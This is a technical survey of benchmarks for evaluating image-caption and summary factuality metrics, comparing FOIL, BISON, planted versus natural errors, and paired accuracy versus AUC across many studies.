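On BISON, a retrieval system scores the caption against each photograph and chooses the photograph with the higher score. For captioning systems, the researchers took the log probability that the system assigns to the caption given each photograph and divided it by the caption's length. Without this adjustment, longer captions would tend to score lower.

They also tried the four caption metrics. Each metric scored the caption against other reference captions for each of the two photographs, and the photograph with the higher score counted as its choice.

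| System or metric | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | retrieval | 85.89% |
| UpDown | captioning | 84.27% |
| ConvNet+BoW | retrieval | 80.48% |
| ShowTell | captioning | 78.79% |
| METEOR | caption metric | 74.44% |
| CIDEr-D | caption metric | 70.78% |
| BLEU-4 | caption metric | 70.73% |
| SPICE | caption metric | 62.79% |
| Guessing | | 50.00% |

Another version of SCAN, using image features from a model trained on 3.5 billion images, reached 86.66 percent. SCAN's mistakes included missing the color of some chairs and the fog on a road.

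The caption metrics don't use the photographs. Step 1 makes the test especially hard for them because it pairs photographs whose captions use similar words, so the references for the wrong photograph often resemble the caption too.

Hu, Misra and van der Maaten also altered the captions to see whether the systems would change their choices. Adding "not" to a caption changed few choices, and SCAN largely ignored word order. A system can therefore do well on BISON by matching objects and colors, even if it ignores "not".

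### How the two benchmarks differ

| | FOIL | BISON |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The image and all but one word of the caption | The caption |
| What changes | One noun | The whole image |
| Source of the wrong item | A program replaces the noun, and a captioning model selects the foil | A program finds a similar photograph, and a person picks a caption that doesn't fit it |
| What the builders removed | Replacements for nouns that only one person used, replacements listed as present, and less likely foils | Pairs without a distinguishing caption, and examples that either checker got wrong |
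| Human checking | A sample of 984 captions | Every example |
| Test examples | 99,480 | 54,253 |
| Training set | Yes | No |

FOIL tests whether a metric can detect one kind of object error, such as a caption that says "dog" when the photograph shows a bird. It does not test for wrong colors, numbers or actions. Each error replaces one noun in the caption with another from a fixed set of 73. A failure is easy to interpret because only one word can be responsible.

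BISON tests whether a metric can tell two photographs apart using an unaltered caption. The caption can mention colors, actions and settings as well as objects, so BISON covers more kinds of visual detail than FOIL. But a correct choice doesn't show which detail the metric used. Two photographs of tennis players may also differ in the court, the crowd and the weather, and any of these might affect the score.

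BISON keeps the caption the same, so a metric that uses only the text gives both photographs the same score and can't do better than chance. In FOIL the text changes, so such a metric may be able to detect the foil from its wording.

BISON's filtering also makes the examples easier. SCAN and UpDown were about 7 percentage points more accurate with the captions that annotators had chosen than with a random caption for the same photograph. Annotators looked for clear differences, and step 3 removed captions that people found ambiguous. BISON is therefore a weak test of how a metric handles borderline cases.

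FOIL and BISON are different tests, but they use mostly the same photographs. FOIL's test set uses 32,150 of COCO's 40,504 validation photographs, and BISON uses 38,680 of them, so at least 30,326 must be in both. Good results on both benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a metric would do well on other kinds of images.

### Why neither gives an error rate

FOIL's errors come from a replacement rule and BISON's captions contain no errors, so neither benchmark samples the mistakes that captioning systems make. A metric's score on either benchmark therefore can't show how often the metric would be wrong in practice.

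For example, suppose a metric catches 95 percent of swapped objects but only 60 percent of other errors, such as wrong colors and numbers. It will score very well on FOIL. But if swapped objects make up a fifth of a captioning system's errors, the metric will catch 67 percent of that system's errors (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60). Calculating the real figure would require a sample of the system's captions with the errors marked.

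Newer benchmarks collect such samples. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) classifies FOIL's hallucinations as "rule-based" and instead uses captions from various vision-language models. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) has one version with errors that Gemini-3-Pro made and another with more varied, planted errors. Its captions average over 200 words, compared with about 12 in FOIL.

FOIL has one foil for every correct caption, whatever the image shows. In *DetailVerifyBench*, by contrast, 26 percent of the captions for nature photographs contain a hallucination, compared with 90 percent of those for posters. A metric that wrongly flags 10 percent of correct captions would raise many more false alarms on the nature photographs, because more of their captions are correct.

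### Later versions of FOIL

Several researchers have adapted FOIL's method to other material. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *EMScore*, made ActivityNet-FOIL for video. It has 1,900 pairs of paragraphs of about three sentences each. One paragraph in each pair is correct, and the other has at least one word replaced, such as "river" with "pool". From the possible foils, they chose the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned its wording the highest probability. A separate paragraph about the same video serves as the reference. BLEU-1 scored the correct paragraph higher in 60 percent of the pairs, and the best version of their own metric did so in 93 percent.

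nocaps-FOIL covers objects outside COCO. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, built it because FOIL favors metrics designed around COCO's list of objects. One of these is CHAIR, which searches a caption for the names of COCO objects and their synonyms, then checks whether they appear in the photograph's annotation or reference captions. Every foil in FOIL is such a name, so CHAIR can find it easily.

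For nocaps-FOIL, a program chose replacements from a list of 600 object classes. It skipped the closest matches, which were often synonyms, and a grammar checker removed faulty sentences, leaving 2,500 pairs. CHAIR's accuracy fell from 92.5 percent on FOIL to 58.3 percent on nocaps-FOIL, where guessing gives 50 percent. It did as badly on photographs that contain only COCO objects, probably because the replacement words were still missing from CHAIR's list. RefCLIPScore, a version of CLIPScore that also uses reference captions, has no fixed list of objects and scored about the same on both benchmarks.

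In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) used FOIL to help train a metric and nocaps-FOIL to help test it. Testing on FOIL pairs doesn't directly measure how well a metric correlates with human judgment, so they also tested theirs on human ratings.

*BRACE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to sound. It used GPT-4o to replace nouns in captions of audio recordings, which produced 10,315 pairs of correct and false captions. In one pair, the false caption changes a woman laughing loudly to a man. About 95 percent of the false captions are the same length as the originals, so length is little help in telling them apart.

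For D-FOIL, Lin, Teng and colleagues (2025) reversed the procedure in *DiscoSG*. They started with multi-sentence machine-written captions that already contained hallucinations, and people corrected 200 of them with as few changes as possible. To guide the corrections, GPT-4.1 wrote a new description of each image, which also serves as the reference. The errors therefore occurred naturally, but the benchmark includes only those that someone noticed.

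A rule that always prefers the longer caption was right for only 2 percent of the D-FOIL pairs, so the corrected caption was almost never longer. If most corrections shortened the text, a metric could score well just by preferring shorter captions.

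## What is learned by planting errors in summaries?

FOIL's method of replacing one word in a correct caption also works on summaries. A tester takes a summary that its source supports, plants an error in it and checks whether the metric's score falls. Benchmarks of this kind differ mainly in whether the error comes from a rule-based program, a person, or a language model whose edits a person checks.

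The edits below illustrate all three. The source is the longer Ebola passage used for FRANK's error types, and the supported summary is "Scientists sequenced the virus's DNA before they ran successful trials, and the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019."

| Writer | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Date swap | … the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Program | Negation | … the FDA did not approve the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
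| Program | Pronoun swap | Scientists sequenced the virus's DNA before she ran successful trials … |
| Person | One-word change | Scientists sequenced the virus's DNA after they ran successful trials … |
| Language model | Reworded clause | … the FDA began reviewing the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. |

The pronoun swap looks wrong even without the passage, but the person's edit reads naturally. That edit can raise the score of a metric that counts words shared with the passage, because the passage contains "after" ("five years after the initial outbreak") but not "before". A language model might make a harmless change, such as replacing "Scientists" with "Researchers", so a person has to check its edits.

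### What GO FIGURE asks of a metric

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set five conditions for a valid factuality metric:

1. **Boundedness:** an altered summary scores no higher than the original and no lower than a random summary of another text.
2. **Sensitivity:** scores fall as errors accumulate.
3. **Robustness:** this holds for different types of error.
4. **Generality:** it also holds for different kinds of text.
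5. **Human correlation:** scores agree with people's judgments.

To test sensitivity, the researchers took 500 reference summaries each from XSum, CNN/DM and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations. A program swapped names and pronouns (entity errors), or negated verbs and replaced adjectives with their opposites (other errors). It tried to plant one, two or three errors in each summary. The researchers averaged each metric's scores for each number of errors, then correlated the three averages with the number of errors. For a valid metric, the correlation should be close to −1.

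Some of the XSum results are:

| Metric and error type | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Random summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA, entity errors | 27.87 | 23.20 | 20.05 | 15.81 | 1.18 |
| FEQA, other errors | 27.87 | 26.94 | 26.55 | 26.06 | 1.18 |
| BERTScore, entity errors | 83.76 | 83.53 | 83.36 | 83.21 | 80.08 |
| ROUGE-1, other errors | 10.61 | 10.76 | 10.86 | 10.92 | 5.44 |

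ROUGE-1 fails because its score rises with the number of errors. Negating a verb adds common words such as "not", which the article probably contains too, so the overlap grows.

FEQA has a correlation of −1.00 for both types of error, although its average score falls by 12 points with entity errors and by less than 2 with the others. A correlation shows that the averages fall in a steady line, but not how far. The summaries also contain fewer errors than their levels suggest, because the program often found nothing to change. XSum summaries at level 3 contained only 1.6 entity errors on average, and 41 percent of those at level 1 contained none.

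Gabriel and colleagues also annotated 250 model-generated summaries from XSum and 250 from SAMSum, and correlated each metric's scores with the summaries' level of error. BERTScore's correlation was only −0.17 on XSum and 0.03 on SAMSum. FEQA's was 0.04 and −0.03.

This doesn't prove that natural errors are much harder to detect, because averaging makes the planted results look stronger. Suppose each error lowers a metric's score by 1 point, but scores also vary between articles with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one, two and three errors are equally common, the correlation over single summaries is:

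r = −0.82 / √(0.82² + 5²) = −0.16

The standard deviation of the number of errors is 0.82. If the tester plants the errors in the same 500 summaries at each level and averages the scores, the differences between articles cancel out and r is close to −1. The human labels were also noisy. Three annotators reached a Krippendorff's α of only 0.32 on a trial set of 30 summaries, and one annotator labeled the rest.

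The direction of the correlations is easier to compare. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLANC-Tune failed the planted test on XSum because their scores rose with planted errors of the second kind. BLANC-Tune measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in missing words in the article. These three metrics also had no negative correlation on the generated XSum summaries, but the same was true of FEQA and a second version of BLANC, which had both passed the planted test. The planted test was therefore useful as a warning, but a metric could pass it and still do badly on real errors.

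### Errors written by people

For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to add a single error to CNN/DM reference summaries with as small an edit as possible. For 100 summaries, they requested one edit for each of seven error types, which gave 693 pairs of original and edited summaries. For another 100, workers could make any error they liked, which gave 196 pairs. At $0.50 each, the 889 edits cost less than $450, not counting qualification tests and the researchers' own checks. When checking the edits, the researchers found that 16 percent of those with a requested error type contained a different type, and relabeled them.

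Some reference summaries already contained errors, so the original in a pair isn't always fully supported. The pair still has a clear right answer because the edited version is worse than the original.

The researchers tested 12 metrics in two ways. What they call consistency is paired accuracy, and they measured discriminability by AUC, which also compares summaries of different articles. These are some of the results on the 693 pairs:

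| Metric | Paired accuracy | Rank | AUC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 1 | 0.601 | 5 |
| CoCo | 90.8% | 2 | 0.564 | 7 |
| DAE | 87.9% | 3 | 0.637 | 3 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 4 | 0.715 | 1 |
| Q² | 65.7% | 11 | 0.642 | 2 |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 12 | 0.572 | 6 |

CoCo compares the probability a language model assigns to the summary with and without the relevant parts of the article. Like BARTScore, it usually gives a summary a lower score after an error is planted in it. But some correct summaries have a low probability to begin with, for instance because of unusual wording, so their scores overlap with those of faulty summaries of other articles.

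Ties may explain Q²'s low paired accuracy. If none of its generated questions concerns the altered word, both summaries in a pair can get the same score. Ma and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the faulty summary scores lower, but a tie counts as half correct in the AUC.

Workers who could choose their own errors often made subtler ones. One summary said that thieves had entered through a building's "communal elevator shaft". A worker who was told to add a particular type of error changed this to "communal staircase", and 9 of the 12 metrics lowered their score. A worker without such instructions changed "communal" to "private", and only 4 did. The article mentions that several businesses use the elevator, and a metric has to infer from this that it isn't private to spot the second error.

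### Errors written by a language model and checked by people

In SummEdits, a benchmark introduced by Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, people check the edits instead of writing them:

1. An annotator reads a document and a summary, and rejects the summary if it contains any inconsistency or other flaw. Only 58 percent passed.
2. ChatGPT makes many small edits to the summary, some harmful and some harmless. The researchers recommend about 30.
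3. The same annotator labels each edited version consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The researchers removed the borderline cases, about 6 percent of the total.

In SummEdits, the annotator reads each document once and then judges only the changes, which saves a lot of time. The benchmark cost about $3,000 for 6,348 summaries in ten domains, including news, US bills and Shakespeare's plays. Laban and colleagues estimate that labeling a new domain costs $300 with this method and would cost $6,000 with FRANK's.

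The annotators' κ rose from 0.82 to 0.92 after the researchers removed borderline cases, so part of the high agreement comes from leaving out summaries that people find hard to judge. Removing them makes the labels more reliable, but real summaries include such cases.

GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.4 percent, compared with an estimated 90.9 percent for people and 65.7 percent for QAFactEval, the best of three specialized metrics. Part of the gap between GPT-4 and people arises because the annotators had already seen the original summary. When GPT-4 also received the original summary, its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent.

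GPT-4's score also depended on the kind of error. It was 92.7 percent for inserted negations but 81.3 percent for words replaced with their opposites. Negations appeared in 18 percent of the inconsistent summaries and opposites in 48 percent, because of how ChatGPT edited the summaries. The same model would have scored higher on a benchmark with a larger share of negations.

Newer models still make mistakes on such tests. On *SummExecEdit* (2024), a later benchmark that also uses edits by language models, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an accuracy of 73 percent.

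### Increasing damage to answers

A pair that differs by one error can't show whether a metric distinguishes slight from severe damage. Gharsallah and colleagues therefore made five versions of each of 100 answers to Google search questions. A language model paraphrased the correct answer to make version A0. A program then marked phrases that state facts, and the model ranked them by importance. The model altered the most important phrases in four groups, one group at a time, and kept the earlier changes, so the damage increases from A1 to A4.

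The metrics compared each version with the correct answer. Scores should fall as damage rises, so the ideal correlation is −1.

| Method | Kendall's τ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS factual correctness, with GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Language model plus entailment classifier (two versions) | −0.96 and −0.94 | −0.82 and −0.83 |
| Six LLM judges | −0.70 to −0.86 | −0.62 to −0.74 |

RAGAS splits both answers into short claims and checks how many match. The second method also splits the answer but checks the claims with an entailment classifier. Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that such pipelines are more reliable than LLM judges.

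The test suits the pipelines, however, because both the levels and the metrics depend on how many facts are wrong. For example, one question is who the United States won its independence from. Versions A1 to A3 change dates and the status of the Fourth of July holiday but still name Britain. Only A4 changes Britain to Spain. A judge that scores mainly on whether the answer is right is unlikely to lower its score much before A4. The judges also had to give whole-number scores from 1 to 5, which makes ties likely.

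The study came out in September 2026, but its experiments are from a 2025 workshop paper. The judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's best models. The judges also compared answers with a reference, whereas a summary metric has to find the relevant facts in a longer document.

### Do planted and natural errors rank metrics the same way?

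A test with planted errors can be useful for choosing a metric even if its absolute scores are low, as long as it ranks metrics correctly. Laban and colleagues tested the same methods on several benchmarks, so the results can be compared directly. The planted errors in the first column came from FactCC's rules, and the natural errors came from summaries by pretrained systems in AggreFact. All figures are balanced accuracies.

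| Method | Planted by rules | Planted by ChatGPT (SummEdits) | Natural (AggreFact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 96.8% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| QAFactEval | 93.6% | 65.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.4% | 73.6% |
| DAE | 67.2% | 55.7% | 76.0% |

The order in the last column is almost the reverse of the order in the first. DAE was about 30 points behind SummaC on rule-based errors but 4 points ahead on natural ones. Someone who chose a metric by the first column would have rejected the one that did best on real summaries.

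The exact order on AggreFact is uncertain because the four scores are so close. AggreFact's labels also contain mistakes, which unfairly lower GPT-4's score. The researchers had an annotator examine 101 summaries that GPT-4 called inconsistent and AggreFact called consistent, and in 80 of them GPT-4 had pointed out a real error. The rule-based test is small, with 25 correct summaries and 125 faulty ones. But these problems probably don't explain why a 30-point deficit disappeared.

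*BUMP* found smaller changes when it compared metrics' AUC rankings on planted errors with their rankings on the natural errors in the CNN/DM part of the QAGS data. Q² and BARTScore kept similar ranks, but QuestEval did well on most of the planted errors and came last on the natural ones. AUC was also much higher on the QAGS data, mostly 0.70 to 0.84. Ma and colleagues conclude that errors written by people are harder to detect. AUC may also be higher because natural summaries differ in length, wording and number of errors, which gives metrics additional clues, while BUMP's pairs differ only in the edit.

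The ranking of metrics can depend on which model plants the errors. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) ranked general-purpose text metrics twice, by how well they tracked damage planted by a language model and by how well they tracked human judgments. For questions in Czech and Slovak, the two rankings correlated at above 0.9 in several tests. For summaries, the correlation was 0.83 when Qwen 3 30B did the damage but 0.04 when Llama 3.3 70B did. The human judgments of summaries measured how much important content was covered, not whether the source supported the summary, so this is only indirect evidence about factuality metrics.

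### Why the results differ

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compares errors generated by rules with those that summarizers make. On XSum, 60 percent of BART's errors involved information that wasn't in the article. On CNN/DM, most errors came from compressing or merging sentences. One summary placed two boys from Delaware "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", although they were in a hospital after a trip there. Swapping a name or a pronoun rarely produces an error like this. Models trained on rule-based errors did poorly on real ones, which fits FactCC's weaker results on pretrained systems.

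The gap persists with more recent models and other kinds of text:

| Task | Model | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating wrong words in image captions (F1) | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Locating wrong words in image captions (F1) | GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Detecting false citations (share found) | GPT-5.1 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The caption results are from *DetailVerifyBench*. F1 combines the share of wrong words that a model flags with the share of flagged words that are wrong. The two models kept the same ranking, so the paper argues that planted errors can be used to compare models. But scores as low as 0.10 and 0.07 make it hard to tell models apart. The citation results are from *HALLMARK* (2026), which describes the two detection rates as comparable. But GPT-5.1 missed 34 percent of the citations that language models had invented and only 15 percent of the planted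 ones.

Evidence also suggests that training on planted errors can prepare a detector for real ones. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a model trained only on errors planted in peer reviews found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real reviews, but it also wrongly flagged 22.1 percent of the material without errors. That is about 250 false alarms if the errors were in 20 different reviews. With only 20 errors to find, a detector that finds 86 percent of errors on average would still find all of them about one time in 20.

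Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe a compromise they call semi-natural errors. In the PsiloQA benchmark, a model has to answer questions without the text it needs, so it makes up facts. The wording is the model's own, but errors caused by missing information are more common than in normal use.

### Errors by newer summarizers

AggreFact's newest systems predate chatbots. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 660 summaries that ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote of 66 short passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspicious parts alone and then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, Krippendorff's α was as low as 0 in some cases. Afterwards, it was 0.75 for telling clearly consistent summaries from clearly harmful ones.

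The 12 detectors tested had balanced accuracies between 45 and 58 percent, close to guessing, and GPT-4-Turbo did best. These scores are much lower than any in the AggreFact column above, but the researchers had chosen passages on which five popular detectors often disagreed. When two detectors disagree about a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on such cases is 50 percent no matter how good they are elsewhere. Three versions of MiniCheck, a detector that played no part in the selection, also scored only 50 to 55 percent, possibly because the same summaries are hard for them too.

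The labels allow some content that the source doesn't support. Annotators could mark an unsupported addition as "benign" if it was true or reasonable, and Bao and colleagues counted benign additions as consistent when they scored the detectors. In about 21 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition, so a metric that requires strict support from the source loses points on those summaries.

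Later judges did better. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent on FaithBench when its prompt included hallucinations people had already annotated. FaithBench contains no planted errors, so it can't show whether a planted test would have predicted which detectors do best on its summaries. To find out, researchers could plant errors in FaithBench's consistent summaries and compare how detectors rank on that test with how they rank on FaithBench.

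## How does picking the right item differ from matching human scores?

A paired test such as FOIL only checks whether the right item scores higher than the wrong one for the same source. A metric can pass it every time and still give scores that mean little one at a time. Suppose a metric scores the captions of two images as follows:

| | True caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
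| Image 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The true caption scores higher for both images, so the paired accuracy is 100 percent. The AUC is only 0.75, because the true caption of image 2 scores below the foil of image 1. A user who accepts every caption scoring above 0.25 will accept both captions of image 1 and reject both of image 2, and so judge only two of the four correctly. No cut-off gets more than three right.

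The metric scores captions of image 1 higher by 0.08, whether or not they are true. This doesn't affect paired accuracy, because both captions in a pair get the same increase.

### How far apart the measures can be

Suppose that each score is the sum of a level that depends on the source, a bonus δ if the text is right, and random variation. If the levels and the random variation follow bell curves with standard deviations β and σ, then:

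paired accuracy = Φ(δ / √(2σ²))

AUC = Φ(δ / √(2σ² + 2β²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Unlike the paired accuracy, the AUC depends on β, the spread between sources. With δ = 0.02, σ = 0.01 and β = 0.04, the paired accuracy is 92 percent but the AUC is 0.63. If half of the texts are right, the best cut-off classifies only 60 percent of all texts correctly.

Real metrics can show gaps this large. On BUMP, the benchmark with errors written by crowd workers, BARTScore had a paired accuracy of 91.9 percent and an AUC of 0.601. Under this model, about 97 percent of the variance among BARTScore's scores for equally faulty summaries comes from the articles and the original summaries, and the other 3 percent comes from the edits.

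Two metrics can also have similar accuracies but different AUCs. Gomes and colleagues report that their metric, BEiTScore, was about as accurate on nocaps-FOIL as other recent encoder-based metrics, but that its AUC improved more clearly. They conclude that its scores better separate correct captions from incorrect ones.

### Choosing a candidate and flagging a text

Paired accuracy is the relevant measure when choosing among several texts about the same source. For example, a system might write ten summaries of an article and show the reader the highest-scoring one. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tested whether entailment classifiers could reduce errors by reranking a summarizer's alternative outputs. They found that off-the-shelf classifiers were not yet good enough, and they released their annotations as a test for later classifiers.

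QAGS scored 72.1 percent on the 373 sentence pairs in this test, with a margin of error of almost 5 points because there are so few pairs. The test has the same paired design as FOIL, but its errors are natural. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) later reported that DAE came close to human performance on the same pairs.

Every pair in this test has exactly one correct sentence. In practice, all the candidate summaries of an article may be wrong, and a metric with perfect paired accuracy would still pick one of them. Deciding whether to show a single text requires scores that are comparable across sources. AUC measures how well scores separate correct texts from incorrect ones across all cut-offs, and balanced accuracy measures this at one cut-off.

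*ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) tests yes-or-no judgments and ranking separately. For yes-or-no judgments, it reports how often ChatGPT recognizes each class of summary. For ranking, the prompt shows ChatGPT two summaries and asks which is more consistent with the article. ChatGPT picks one without scoring either, so this prompt can't be used to judge whether a summary is faulty on its own.

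Training can also depend on comparisons between summaries of the same source. When Wan and Bansal used CLIPBERTScore as a reward, the summarizer wrote two summaries of each input, one by random sampling and one by always choosing the most likely next word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if its reward was the higher of the two and less likely if it was the lower. Any part of the reward that depends only on the article or the image is the same for both summaries, so it cancels out when their rewards are subtracted. The researchers alternated CLIPBERTScore with ROUGE-2, a word-overlap reward. On 100 test examples, the human score for consistency with the text rose from 88.7 to 95.0 percent, but the score for the image rose only from 52.7 to 55.0 percent.

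### One metric on five tests

Wan and Bansal evaluated CLIPBERTScore or its parts with paired tests, a four-way choice task and human labels, so their results show how much a metric's ranking depends on the test.

The image half of the metric, CLIP-S, is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each image and each summary sentence. The text half, BERT-S, is the precision version of BERTScore, with embeddings from a language model trained on entailment. The full metric is:

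CLIPBERTScore = 0.25 × CLIP-S + 0.75 × BERT-S

The researchers chose these weights because they gave the best correlation with a small set of human labels. In one example, the summary "Cut just the tip of the nails" agrees with an article about trimming nails, but the picture shows how to find the quick, the sensitive part of the nail. CLIP-S is 17.91 and BERT-S is 94.36 (both multiplied by 100), so the combined score is 75.25.

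**MUFAME** provides the human labels. Wan and Bansal built it from WikiHow, a website of illustrated how-to articles. They treated the first sentence of each step as a summary of the rest. Four systems, two of which used the pictures, also summarized each step. Three crowd workers judged whether each of the five summaries was faithful to the text and, separately, whether it was faithful to the picture. Each label was decided by majority vote, and a summary counted as faithful overall only if it was labeled faithful to both. The test set has 965 summaries of 193 steps. Agreement among the workers, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.50.

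**WikiHowFact** is a multiple-choice task built from the same website. The metric receives a step's text, its picture or both, and scores four summaries, one of which is right. The wrong summaries come from random articles, articles in the same category or articles with similar pictures. Random guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. One step is about quarantining parrots with a contagious virus, and its right summary is "Isolate birds that already have the disease." The wrong summaries are about toys for a hamster, objects in a crate and sick quail.

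The table also includes CLIPText-S, which compares texts using CLIP's text embeddings, and the triplet network, which is an image metric. Wan and Bansal trained the triplet network on WikiHow to place each picture closer to its own summary than to a wrong one.

| Metric | FOIL | BISON | WikiHowFact, random / similar | MUFAME | FRANK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S (image) | 90.1% | 86.03% | 81.1% / 60.2% | 0.22 | |
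| Triplet network (image) | 60.5% | 63.16% | 82.2% / 65.2% | 0.25 | |
| CLIPText-S (text) | 92.0% | | 91.1% / 82.8% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| BERT-S (text) | 93.6% | | 86.2% / 82.0% | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The figures for MUFAME and FRANK are Pearson correlations. All the others are accuracies, although the paper also calls them correlations. On MUFAME, the paper compares the image metrics with the picture labels and the text metrics with the text labels. On FOIL, the text metrics had four reference captions, while the image metrics had none. On FRANK, BERT-S reached 0.31 after the researchers tuned it on FRANK's validation set.

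**CLIP-S.** An accuracy of 90.1 percent and a correlation of 0.22 are on different scales, so the gap needs a conversion. If the labels are yes or no in equal numbers and the scores follow bell curves, a correlation r corresponds to this AUC:

AUC = Φ(√2 × r / √(1 − r²))

An r of 0.22 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, so CLIP-S is much weaker on MUFAME than on FOIL. Noisy labels explain little of this gap. With a κ of 0.50, the majority label of three annotators has a reliability of about 0.75, and correcting for that raises r only from 0.22 to 0.25.

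Differences between pictures could explain more, because they lower correlation but not paired accuracy. The errors also differ, since a FOIL caption names an object that isn't there, while a WikiHow summary can name the right objects but describe the wrong action. MUFAME has five summaries for every step, so its labels could distinguish between these explanations. If CLIP-S usually scores the faithful summaries of a step above the unfaithful ones, differences between pictures are the main problem.

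The triplet network had the highest correlation with the picture labels of any metric that used only the image, but its lead over CLIP-S was 0.03, which could easily be chance with 965 summaries. On FOIL and BISON, it scored not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Its training on WikiHow pictures did not carry over to everyday photographs.

CLIPText-S beat BERT-S on WikiHowFact but was far behind it on MUFAME's text labels. DAE shows the opposite pattern, with about 70 percent on WikiHowFact and a correlation of 0.50 on MUFAME. Most wrong summaries in WikiHowFact are about a different subject, so a metric can reject them by topic. The summaries in MUFAME are all about the right step, so a metric has to detect their errors.

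On FOIL, the four reference captions help CLIPText-S because the right noun normally appears in at least one of them. CLIPText-S doesn't have this advantage on FRANK, and CLIP's text encoder is also poorly suited to news articles because it learned from single-sentence captions and reads at most 77 tokens.

### Can a metric match image labels without using the image?

CLIPBERTScore correlates at 0.42 with MUFAME's picture labels, almost twice as high as its image half. The improvement has to come from BERT-S, which doesn't use the picture. If the two halves are uncorrelated, BERT-S on its own must have a correlation of at least 0.36 with the picture labels:

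√(0.42² − 0.22²) = 0.36

Wan and Bansal call this improvement "positive transfer" between the two halves. A simpler explanation is that the same summaries tend to fail both checks, as when a garbled summary fits neither the text nor the picture. The correlations also pool the outputs of four systems with the original sentences, so a metric can correlate better just by giving low scores to a weak system's output. A good correlation with image labels is therefore weak evidence that a metric uses the images.

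BISON rules out this route because both photographs come with the same caption, so CLIP-S's score of 86.03 percent is good evidence that it uses the image. The paper's claim that CLIP-S beats SCAN, the best earlier system, is less well supported. SCAN scored 85.89 percent, and the 0.14-point difference is within the margin of error even with 54,253 examples. Wan and Bansal tried eight versions of CLIP, and only one scored above 85.89 percent. The stronger version of SCAN in the original BISON paper reached 86.66 percent.

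Accuracy also depends on whether the picture or the summary stays the same. WikiHowFact reverses an older task in which the metric sees one summary and chooses among four pictures. CLIP-S scored 87.8 percent on the older task with random alternatives and 70.9 percent with similar ones, compared with 81.1 and 60.2 percent on WikiHowFact. People scored 92 and 86 percent on the older task. A likely reason CLIP-S did worse on WikiHowFact is that some summaries score fairly high with almost any picture. This is harmless when the summary stays the same, but it causes errors when the metric chooses among summaries.

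### FOIL is nearly saturated

Later metrics have closed most of the gap to 100 percent on FOIL. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) compares its own metric, a fine-tuned language model that takes images as input, with many earlier ones. The table shows some of the metrics that use no reference captions. For Flickr8k-Expert and Composite, which contain human ratings of captions, it gives Kendall's τ.

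| Metric | FOIL | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 87.2% | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| PAC-S | 89.9% | 0.543 | 0.557 |
| HICEScore | 93.1% | 0.564 | 0.579 |
| BLIP2Score | 94.3% | 0.525 | 0.615 |
| Pearl | 96.7% | 0.566 | 0.584 |
| FLEUR | 96.8% | 0.530 | 0.635 |
| DISCODE | 98.2% | 0.581 | 0.649 |
| Rigel | 98.7% | 0.599 | 0.643 |

With four references, Pearl reaches 97.2 percent, G-VEval (a GPT-4o judge) 98.4 percent and Rigel 99.2 percent.

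FOIL still distinguishes old metrics from new ones. Of the 28 pairs of metrics in the table, it ranks 23 in the same order as Flickr8k-Expert and 26 in the same order as Composite. But the last four metrics in the table are within 2 points of one another on FOIL, while their τ on Flickr8k-Expert ranges from 0.530 to 0.599. Pearl and FLEUR are practically tied on FOIL, yet Pearl is ahead on Flickr8k-Expert and FLEUR on Composite.

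With about 32,000 pairs, a difference of 2 points is too large to be chance, but it may not mean much. An error rate of 1.3 percent is roughly 400 pairs, and an unknown number of FOIL's foils are true, so it is unclear how much real improvement is still possible.

Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*, interpret Pearl's score as a sign that the metric is robust against hallucinations. That conclusion is too broad for a test that only swaps nouns from a list of 73. Speed may be a better reason to choose Pearl, which took 0.043 hours to evaluate captions for three standard test sets, compared with 3.7 hours for FLEUR and 11 for G-VEval.

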